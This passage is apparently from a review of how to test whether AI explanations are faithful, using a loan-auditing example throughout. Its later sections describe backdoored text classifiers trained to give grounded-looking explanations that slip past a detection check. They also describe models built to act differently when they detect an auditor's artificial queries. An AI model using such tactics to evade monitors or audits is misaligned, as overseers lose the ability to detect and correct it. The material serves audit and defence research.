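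The first version also described ratings of trust and clarity as poor predictors of performance, but its own figures don't support that very well. On the visual puzzles, probabilities had the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and also the highest accuracy. On the LSAT, the language model's explanation ranked first on all four measures. The only rating that clearly diverged from accuracy was confidence in the first experiment. Ratings may therefore be a fair guide to which kind of support people will use well, at least on some tasks. But Cohen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the explanations were faithful, so the good ratings and decisions don't establish fidelity.

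### What plausibility is needed for

An explanation also fails if nobody can use it, however faithful it is. Šekrst and Geld imagine an extreme case where the two networks of a natural language autoencoder develop a private code. The first might describe an activation as "bagh kel kel 35", and the second could rebuild the activation perfectly, but a human reader would learn nothing. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their own method. Their maps of causal effects could serve as explanations by themselves, but people would struggle to interpret them when many activations matter at once.

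Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation actionable if it helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may be too technical to act on. The refused loan applicant could do little with a diagram of the circuit that carries her postcode, but she would have grounds to complain if she were told that the model refused her because of her postcode.

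Plausibility tests are therefore useful for choosing between explanations that have already passed fidelity tests, and for testing whether the intended readers understand them. To test understanding, an auditor would do better to ask the applicant what change would have led to approval than whether she trusts the explanation, because the auditor can check only the first answer against the model.

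If the applicant can't follow the explanation, someone has to rewrite it, most obviously with a language model. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such rewriting can leave out causes or invent them. The auditor has to test the new wording for fidelity as well, because the earlier score applies only to the original.

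## Do the tests get known cases right?

An auditor should check that a fidelity test is accurate before relying on it. This is hard because nobody knows the true explanation of an ordinary model's output, so she has nothing to compare the test's score with. If two tests disagree about the bank's model, she can't tell from the scores alone which is wrong.

An auditor can learn more about the tests by running them on cases where she already knows the answer. A negative control is a case with nothing to explain, such as a network with random weights, and a sound test shouldn't find a convincing explanation for it. A positive control is a case where someone has built in the cause, and a sound test should favour the explanation that names it. She needs both kinds, because a test that rejected every explanation would pass all the negative controls.

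### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two negative controls on saliency maps, attributions that highlight the important pixels in an image. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and the networks memorised over 95% of those labels. In both cases, a map that reflects what the original network learned should change.

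Maps made from plain gradients changed when the weights were randomised, but maps from a popular variant, Guided Backpropagation, stayed almost the same. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. Someone who saw a crisp outline of a bird could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird's shape.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird remained visible in the maps after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

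Passing this check is weak evidence, because it shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it describes them correctly. Failing it may be partly due to the images. When an image has one object on a blank background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the weights are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained separate models to identify different objects. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each model and passed.

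### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It cites examples involving attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction.

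The paper's remedy is to run the same method on randomised copies of the network and count how often they score as well as the real one. The p-value is calculated as in ICE, but with randomised networks instead of random sets of words. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

One experiment used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an early language model. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only at the middle layers.

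BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "wonderful". The comparison separates what the network has computed from what was already in the words, and a claim about the network's mechanism needs evidence of the computation.

The paper also argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. An analyst would state in advance which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it can take and how to measure its errors. She would then report how large the errors are, how much the explanation varies with the data and settings, and whether other explanations fit equally well. More data reduces random variation, but it doesn't help her choose between explanations that give the same answers to every question asked.

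For example, suppose the bank's model copies the fact that a postcode is poor into two components, A and B, and refuses the loan if either is active. If the analyst ablates everything outside a proposed circuit, the circuits "A", "B" and "A and B" all reproduce every decision. Choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between A and B. To break it, she can take an applicant from a rich postcode and activate A:

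| Proposed circuit | Reproduces normal decisions? | Prediction when A is activated | Prediction when B is activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Refuse | Approve |
| B | Yes | Approve | Refuse |
| A and B | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| The model itself | | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the circuit with both components gets every answer right. The analyst could identify it because she knew which components to activate. In a large network, she often won't know, because backup routes may operate only in some contexts. The paper recommends that she then report all the circuits that fit.

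### When the mapping does the work

Activating A or B in this example is an interchange intervention, since it gives a component the value it would have on another input. Real networks rarely store a variable in a single component, so researchers learn a mapping that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, a simple kind of linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

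Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted and can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

Two of the assumptions explain why. The first is that every input produces different activations in each layer, so the activations always identify the input, and the second is that some activation in each layer leads to each possible output. The mapping can therefore act as a lookup table. For each swap, it can identify the two inputs, find the answer the algorithm predicts, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. Accuracy is then 100% even if the network never computes the algorithm's variables. With a mapping this flexible, an auditor could confirm both that a model adds by carrying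 the 1 and that it uses some other correct method.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on networks that can't. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi then gave it to someone, and it should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm's single internal variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using small invertible neural networks as the mappings.

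They reached 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size with random weights, which can't do the task. They also found less accurate matches for the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had failed to learn the task.

These accuracies came from held-out sentences, so ordinary held-out testing didn't reveal the problem. But accuracy was low when the researchers trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another. The private test set in the MIB benchmark also uses new names, so it is a better safeguard than a random selection of similar sentences.

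The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the perfect mapping. In another experiment, on a yes/no task, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of mapping. The researchers attribute this to the mapping network being too small. In practice, a flexible mapping makes false matches much easier to find, but some matches still fail.

They discuss three ways to restrict the test:

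- **Use linear mappings** if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear mapping rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But a linear mapping can miss information stored in other ways.
- **Report accuracy together with the mapping's complexity.** The researchers know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex mapping.
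- **Test on inputs that differ in kind**, such as sentences with new names.

The randomised copies from the salmon paper are a useful addition. If an auditor can fit the same type of mapping to a randomised copy of the bank's model with the same accuracy, the accuracy isn't evidence about what the bank's model learned.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also give wrong results. Suppose one coordinate in a model records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", but nothing later in the model uses it. Another coordinate controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". A linear mapping can treat the diagonal between the two as a single variable. Copying that variable's value from "the woman" into "the man" raises both coordinates by 2, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". Gender then appears to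 control the verb, although it has no effect on the verb in normal use.

In this invented case, running the model without a swap would expose the mistake, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. But the researchers also found features of this kind in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that a correct explanation has to match the network under intervention, but a match doesn't prove the explanation correct.

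### Networks with built-in circuits

Negative controls can reveal that a test is too easy to pass. Researchers need models whose mechanisms they know to check whether correct explanations pass. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 such models. They are small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and almost all carry out a short program.

A tool called Tracr can compile such a program directly into a network, but most of the resulting weights are zero, which is nothing like an ordinary trained network. The researchers therefore trained new networks to imitate the compiled ones, with three requirements:

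- The network gives the right output.
- Swapping the activation of a component assigned to a step of the program changes the output as the program predicts.
- Swapping the activation of any other component leaves the output unchanged.

The third requirement was new. In networks trained without it, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output, so the supposedly known circuit was incomplete.

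Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the networks and measured how well each ranked the true connections above the rest. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did significantly better than every method except the gradient-based EAP-IG. Plain EAP did poorly. Earlier work with hand-found circuits had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. ACDC was clearly better on this benchmark (p ≈ 0.0004), so the benchmark can reveal differences that the hand-found circuits did not.

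EAP-IG and ACDC did not differ significantly across 16 networks, but that doesn't establish the paper's claim that EAP-IG is "as good as" ACDC. A version of subnetwork probing that works on connections also did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, yet it was significantly worse than ACDC.

The answer key is limited too, because the circuits are known only with respect to certain interventions. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, only components in the intended circuits affected the output, but when they used zeros, other components did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that using zeros is an unreliable intervention. The same limit applies to Geng and colleagues' finding that fidelity scores can favour the worse of two circuits, since that finding came partly from semi-synthetic models.

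### Models with edited beliefs

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, build positive controls for written explanations. They edit one copy of a language model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

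The researchers use each fidelity test to score both explanations for the same copy. The test's causal diagnosticity is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher, so random choice would score 50%. The table shows these percentages for two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order.

| Fidelity test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
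|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word and look for a mention of it | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| See whether the explanation helps predict the answer | 1.3 / 7.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 0.5 / 2.0 |
| Compare which words influenced the answer and the explanation | 55.4 / 54.0 | 55.1 / 46.6 | 47.5 / 56.0 |
| The same comparison for a chain of thought | 55.9 / 59.8 | 53.9 / 50.6 | 49.0 / 54.0 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 75.2 / 41.6 | 46.8 / 28.6 | 49.0 / 46.5 |
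| Replace the reasoning with dots | 82.4 / 28.0 | 43.2 / 26.6 | 51.5 / 47.0 |
| Add mistakes to the reasoning | 49.3 / 40.5 | 57.9 / 41.7 | 44.0 / 55.0 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 56.1 / 56.3 | 60.9 / 58.1 | 51.0 / 53.5 |

No test was reliably better than chance. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked very well for Qwen on fact-checking but very badly for Gemma on the same questions. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, but it only just beat chance. On the multi-step questions, no test was significantly better than chance.

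The scores near zero make the first two tests look worse than they are. These tests give only a few different values, so the two explanations usually tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. If a tie counted as half a success, a test that always tied would get 50%. Zaman and Srivastava found that graded versions of four tests did much better than yes/no versions, but part of that improvement must come from fewer ties.

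The second test also had little chance of succeeding, because it measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's original answer, and both explanations imply "No". Having the observer predict the model's answer to a changed question, such as "Is Rihanna a researcher?", would distinguish the two explanations. The counterfactual version of simulatability uses this kind of prediction, so the low scores aren't evidence against it.

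The edits also may not always have worked. To check, the researchers measured whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did so on fact-checking, but less than half the time on a fourth task, analogies between cities and countries, so the table omits that task. The answer key was least reliable on the analogies, which also produced the study's highest score, 93.9%.

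The type of edit also mattered. In the main experiments, the researchers put the false fact in the prompt. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, the test that uses dots fell from 82.4% to 45.9% on fact-checking, and the test that cuts the reasoning short fell from 75.2% to 48.4%. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of results for this task, but it comes from two tests that scored near zero both times. Among the other six, tests that scored higher with one type of edit did not tend to score higher with the other.

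### Texts with known causes

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, test explanations that say how much a concept, such as an applicant's race or work experience, affects a model's prediction. To measure the true effect on one prediction, they need the same text as it would have been if the concept had been different. They get it by controlling how the text is produced:

1. They write a causal model that specifies how the concepts affect one another. In their CV-screening dataset, for example, gender affects education and work experience.
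2. They draw a value for each concept and have GPT-4o write a text from those values, using a set template and a fictional author's background.
3. They change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template, background and random factors.
4. They run the model under study on both texts. The difference between its predictions is the reference effect.

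The other two datasets involve workplace violence against nurses and disease diagnosis from forum posts. The next table gives results averaged over the datasets and five models. The error is the distance between the explanation and the reference effect. The last column shows how often the explanation correctly ordered the effects of two changes; guessing would be right about half the time.

| Explanation method | Error | Correct order |
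|---|---|---|
| Match with a similar text, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Match on predicted probabilities for every concept | 0.44 | 69% |
| Match on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 69% |
| Match using a general sentence-similarity model | 0.49 | 65% |
| Match using a pretrained model without further training | 0.51 | 64% |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 49% |
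| Erase the concept from the activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Matching finds another text in which the concept has the desired value and compares the model's predictions for the two texts. Even the best matching method made serious mistakes. When GPT-4o screened CVs, the concepts with the largest overall effects were work experience, education and race. The method listed education, work experience and age, which would have misled an auditor looking for racial bias.

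On CEBaB, an earlier benchmark in which people rewrote restaurant reviews by hand, the order was reversed and rewriting by a language model beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, and that this skill helps less when the answer key comes from a causal model. But their own benchmark may also favour matching because the matched texts come from the same process as the test texts, so each benchmark seems to favour methods that resemble how it was built.

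The two answer keys can also measure different effects, so an explanation could be right about one and wrong about the other. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change her education and work experience, so the reference effect includes these indirect effects. The auditor who swapped only the postcode on the loan application measured its direct effect.

### Do the results carry over?

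Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in their small networks won't find them in large language models. This is plausible when the method itself is at fault. But they also found that gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because they had trained the networks to match the programs perfectly. The small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and might not occur in an ordinary model. In the MIB benchmark, which includes much larger language models, a gradient-based method performed best overall.

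It is harder to generalise from a test's success on known cases than from its failure. Each InterpBench network does one task, whereas a language model does thousands with the same components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which also uses semi-synthetic circuits, acknowledges that they are smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many natural ones. Sun makes a similar point about tests of chain of thought, whose known answers are still tied to particular tasks and constructions.

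The way researchers build in a cause also matters, as it did for the implanted behaviours in auditing games. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers should check that a model has learned the intended behaviour, that it has kept its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still look natural. In their experiments with demographic bias in clinical reasoning, training on pairs of better and worse answers kept models closer to the original than training on example answers did.

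The most informative controls for an audit are therefore models that closely resemble the one being audited. The loan auditor could ask the bank to train one copy of its model on decisions that depend on postcode and another on decisions that depend on income, using the same application forms. She would check that her test gives the right explanation the higher score for each copy, and that no explanation scores well for a third copy with random weights. If the test fails any of these checks, she has little reason to trust its score for the real model.

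If the test succeeds, she knows it can detect a strong postcode rule in a model of this kind. It might still miss a weak preference that matters only in close cases, as religion seems to have done in the real loan experiment. She could look for the weakest preference the test can detect by training more copies in which postcode has less and less influence, and noting where the test stops detecting it.

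## What do adversarial stress tests show?

Most fidelity scores are averages, which can hide a small group of very bad explanations. A stress test is a search for conditions under which an explanation misleads.

Suppose two explanation methods each misdescribe the bank's model 5% of the time on average. For every applicant, the first method's explanation is wrong for 5% of similar applications. The second method's explanations are perfect for 90% of applicants but wrong half the time for the other 10%, who might all live in poor postcodes. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) sets a limit on acceptable error and measures the share of explanations that exceed it. With a limit of 20%, none of the first method's explanations are bad, but 10% of the second's are. A stress test searches for the applicants with the worst explanations. One confirmed failure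 disproves a claim that the explanations are always reliable, but it doesn't show how common failures are.

### What changes and what stays the same

Stress tests differ in what the tester holds fixed.

| Design | Measure | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction stays and the explanation moves | How few of their top-ranked features two explanations share | The explanation depends on something other than the model's reasons |
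| The explanation stays and the prediction moves | How often two inputs with different predictions get the same explanation | The explanation leaves out whatever changed the prediction |
| Both stay and only the wording changes | How much readers' trust in the answer changes | Readers are responding to style |

The first design also covers a provider who chooses between explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that one prediction can have several valid counterfactual explanations, and that a provider can exploit this. Suppose a bank would have approved an applicant if she had earned £5,000 more, or if she had lived in another postcode. If the bank only ever mentions income, it misleads its customers even though what it tells them is true. A fidelity test of the income explanation would not reveal this, so the auditor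 has to generate other explanations and see what the bank left out.

### Why stability is not fidelity

In the first design, a change in the explanation is a fault only if the factors behind the model's decision stayed the same. For example, if a model refuses anyone with a poor postcode or a recent default, a correct explanation cites the postcode for some applicants and the default for others. An explanation that cited income for everyone would be wrong every time, even though it never changed.

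Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, found a real case of explanations that were too stable. They took a classifier trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and chose pairs of people who differed in at most two features but received different predictions. LIME and integrated gradients gave both people in a pair the same scores, even for the features that differed. SHAP, another popular attribution method, gave them different scores. It mixes a person's values with other people's and averages each feature's effect on the output. The benchmark that supplied the classifier rewards the constant scores, because it uses one fixed set of weights as the right explanation for everybody.

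Constant scores may correctly report the weights of a linear model, which gives each year of age the same weight for everyone. But they can't explain why two people received different predictions, because the predictions also depend on each person's age. The auditor therefore has to establish what a score measures before deciding whether it should have changed.

### When test inputs don't look real

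Attacks on audits break an assumption that the auditor relies on. LIME and SHAP rely on the model treating artificial inputs as it treats real ones. Both methods can create unrealistic applications, such as one from a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. A dishonest bank could deploy a model that decides by religion when an application looks real and by some harmless feature when it looks artificial. LIME and SHAP would then identify the harmless feature, because it did determine the model's decisions on the artificial inputs they tested.

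Researchers call this fairwashing, which means using explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. It can defeat fidelity tests as well. If an erasure test also uses artificial-looking inputs, removing the harmless feature may change the output, which would give the false explanation a high score.

Rawal and colleagues propose a method, also called Rule of Thumb, that sends the model no artificial inputs. It uses only a record of real inputs and the outputs the model gave for them. From these it learns a function f for each feature, so that for any selection J of the features:

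output ≈ F(G + the sum of f(x) over the features in J)

Here x is the feature's value, G is the best guess when nothing is known about the person, and F converts the total into a probability when the output is a yes/no decision. During training, the method hides features at random, so it learns to make a rough prediction from partial information. A feature's importance is how much one's prediction of the model's output should change after learning the feature's value. LIME and SHAP instead measure how much the output itself changes when the feature's value changes.

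The researchers recreated an earlier attack using three datasets. The models based their decisions on one sensitive feature for real inputs and on one or two decoy features for artificial inputs. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first. Rule of Thumb has two figures where its results differed between the model built to fool LIME and the one built to fool SHAP.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP | Rule of Thumb |
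|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, one decoy | Gender | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, one decoy | Race | 0% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS, two decoys | Race | 0.3% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, one decoy | Race | 0% | 4.0% | 89.5% / 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, two decoys | Race | 0% | 1.0% | 91.0% / 90.0% |

Rule of Thumb clearly resists this attack, but the test conditions favored it. The sensitive feature alone determined every real decision, so it was the best possible predictor of the output, and most of the decoys were invented features the researchers added to the data.

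Correlated features are harder for the method because it is purely observational, as Rawal and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the bank's model scores applicants only by the wealth of their postcode, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income, and Rule of Thumb hides each feature half the time. If both features are on a standard scale and the method fits a straight line to each, the best weights p for postcode and i for income satisfy p + 0.4i = 1 and i + 0.4p = 0.8, which gives p ≈ 0.81 and i ≈ 0.48. The explanation for an applicant with a very low income and an average postcode would then cite her income, which the model never used.

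Changing the income and the postcode separately would expose that mistake, but it requires artificial applications, which a model built to deceive auditors might treat differently. An auditor can reduce this risk by replacing the postcode in a genuine application with another real one, since the result should look much like any other application.

Auditors who can't query a model sometimes train a mimic on its recorded outputs and explain the mimic, assuming that both work the same way. Rawal and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating an audit of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organisation. Their five mimics were similarly accurate (69% to 72%). All five gave the most weight to whether the brand was Amazon's own, but their weights for the other features differed. One gave a column of random noise nearly as much weight as the brand. A company could therefore dismiss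 an unwelcome finding by saying that it reflects the mimic and not the company's model.

Rule of Thumb also indicated that products sold by Amazon itself had an advantage. Rawal and colleagues say the mimics had hidden this, but two of their own mimics, both simple logistic regressions, ranked that feature second. Like the mimics, Rule of Thumb fits a simple model to the outputs, so its results also depend on a modelling choice.

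### What an audit of explanations can prove

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanation methods limited to a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable" of certifying fair reasoning. Their proof sketch uses a model that behaves like an unfair one on real inputs and like a fair one on the auditor's queries. Its explanations match the fair model's, so it passes the audit.

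This conclusion is broader than the argument supports. The construction needs a difference between the queries and the real inputs, so it doesn't work against a method that uses only real inputs. The formal statement also defines fairness in terms of the explanations themselves, so two models with the same explanation for every input would be either both fair or both unfair. The argument does show that passing a test based on artificial queries can't certify how a model treats real people.

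An auditor who relies on real cases may have too few to check an explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who sees only a sample of decisions and their explanations. Each explanation covers a region of similar cases, and she can check it only against sampled cases in that region. They proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data she needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of cases in the smallest region. In one constructed example with d features, a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers no more than 3^(1 − d) of all cases. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion, and customers who pooled their explanations could never check them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even with that access, they regard a close match between explanation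 and model as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

Typical cases may be easier to audit. *XAudit* (2022) studied auditors who use explanations to investigate a model and found that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries needed. However, it leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future work, and those are the cases that matter when the provider is dishonest.

Even an accurate explanation may reveal very little. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) find that for several popular methods, a reader who sees both a prediction and its explanation can rule out nothing about the model's other predictions if the model could be arbitrarily complex. This holds for gradients when the model could be any smooth function, and for SHAP when it could be a decision tree of any depth.

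Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a score of −1 and approves scores above 0. The explanation is a gradient, which shows her score rising by 0.5 for each extra £1,000 of income. If the gradient can change abruptly, earning £3,000 more might not help her. But if the bank also proves that the gradient never changes by more than 0.02 per £1,000, her score with £3,000 more would be −1 + 3 × 0.5, give or take 0.09, or between 0.41 and 0.59, so she would be certain of approval. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients become informative under limits of this kind. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence of how quickly the gradient can change, since the explanation alone may not support any prediction about other applications.

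All of this assumes that the bank deploys the model it showed the auditor. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers companies that present a compliant model during the audit and deploy another one afterwards. It concludes that audits with finite resources can't eliminate such manipulation.

### Hidden triggers in text classifiers

Sometimes the attacker tampers with the model before the owner receives it. A backdoored classifier behaves normally unless a text contains a hidden trigger, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. Ordinary testing misses this because the test texts don't contain the trigger. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tried to catch texts with triggers by asking the classifier for a short summary of its reasons along with the label.

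Their main check, Groundedness Drift, measures how far the summary departs from the text. The score is 1 minus whichever is higher, the share of the summary's content words that appear in the text or the summary's similarity to the closest clause. They set the threshold on 256 clean texts, aiming to flag 5% of clean inputs for review.

The tests covered two models with 7 billion parameters, five datasets and four kinds of trigger, for a total of 40 combinations. Before the check, at least 98.7% of attacks succeeded. In 39 combinations, fewer than 10% of the triggered texts both got the attacker's label and passed the check, and in most the share was below 2%. The exception was the Qwen model with one kind of trigger in AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, where 50.3% got through. The same kind of trigger got through only 1% of the time on the Mistral model, so the failure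 seems to depend on how each model writes its summaries.

The check worked because the attackers had changed the label but neglected the summary. Liu and Zou then trained the Qwen model on AG News to give the attacker's label along with explanations that looked grounded in the text. With a threshold that flagged 10% of clean texts, between 69% and 92% of attacks passed Groundedness Drift.

A second check did better. The classifier quoted its evidence, then labeled the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. Between 46% and 63% of attacks still passed. Even when the check was set to flag 20% of clean texts, between 43% and 51% passed. One weakness is that the compromised model verifies its own evidence. Another is that an exact quotation can still contain the attacker's sentence.

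Liu and Zou therefore call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". They distinguish three questions: whether the explanation is grounded in the input, whether the cited text supports the label, and whether that text caused the decision. Their checks gave a strong signal on the first question and a partial one on the second, but did not answer the third. In the loan case, "her income is £20,000" could be copied correctly from the form and be a sensible reason for refusal, yet the model might have decided by postcode. An odd explanation is a good reason to send a case to a person, but a normal-looking one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

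### Do readers notice when the answer is wrong?

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations designed to preserve people's trust in wrong answers. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

The trust miscalibration gap is the average trust with the misleading explanations minus the average trust with the honest ones. A negative gap means people trusted the right answers more.

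| Responses | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
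| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the difference is not statistically significant. That row covers only the roughly 65% of responses in which people said they had relied on the explanation, so it leaves out those who had used their own knowledge and were best able to spot a mistake. Across all responses, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers, so the overall gap was negative by the paper's own formula, although the paper's introduction describes a positive one. The gaps on hard questions and in the medical and business fields are more worrying because they were positive, meaning that people trusted wrong answers more than right ones.

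The main comparison also varies more than the wording, since the honest explanations supported right answers and the misleading ones supported wrong answers. A test of wording alone would show people the same wrong answer with different explanations. Fan and colleagues varied the style, but they used 126 combinations, so each combination received only about 49 ratings of wrong answers. Their ranking of individual styles is therefore uncertain.

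Younger people and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap was −0.14 for participants aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 for those aged 65 and over, although the older group was small. The gap was −0.19 for people with at most some college education and −0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree.

Fan and colleagues also count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable. This group gave wrong answers a relatively high average trust rating of 4.61, but it gave right answers 5.78. The gap of −1.17 means this group told the two apart better than most groups did. An auditor should report both the level of trust in wrong answers and the gap, because either figure alone would mislead readers about this group.

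The participants were not trained professionals, and three quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, unlike in ordinary use. They also rated their trust without having to act on it, whereas the user studies of plausibility counted which answers people accepted. A bank could run a more realistic test with its own loan officers, using wrong decisions from the cases they find hardest to check.

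## How much evidence does a verdict need?

An auditor can use stress tests to find failures, but to support a claim that an explanation is usually reliable, she has to estimate an average. She needs to know how many trials to run and how far the result could be from the true figure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how to attach margins of error to fidelity scores. The margins remain valid even if she checks the results during the experiment or changes what she tests as she goes.

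### What the average covers

Asiaee defines a fidelity score as an average over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. The auditor declares both in advance, and changing either one changes the claim. For the loan model, the inputs might be last year's applications, and each intervention might replace the applicant's postcode with that of another applicant chosen at random.

A simplified network's fidelity score can depend heavily on how much the test disturbs it. In an experiment with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, Asiaee made simplified versions of a small network that recognises the digits. Some versions kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each trial, every retained unit had a fixed chance of taking its value from a different image, and the simplified network passed if it gave the same answer as the original after the same swap. The version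 that kept the units with the most variable activations passed 99.0% of trials when the chance of a swap was 10%, but only 68.9% when it was 50%. Both figures correctly describe its fidelity, under mild and severe disturbance respectively.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue similarly, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, that the score from a test that changes the input depends on which comparisons the tester makes, what counts as a good result, and how she combines the results. American credit rules show why the choice of comparison matters. A lender must give a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and the official guidance gives two methods as examples for finding them: comparing her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The two methods might produce different main reasons,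 such as her income under one and her debts under the other.

### How many trials?

If the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is always sufficient for scores between 0 and 1:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the acceptable chance that the true average lies outside it. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so she needs 738 trials. If the explanation passed 92% of them, she could report a fidelity between 87% and 97%. Halving the margin would take four times as many trials.

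Each trial needs a newly drawn application and a newly drawn intervention. Running 738 interventions on one woman's application would support a claim only about that application.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The guarantee also requires the auditor to calculate the interval once, after all 738 trials. If she instead checks every 50 trials and stops as soon as the result supports the explanation, she has many opportunities to stop when the running average is high only by chance.

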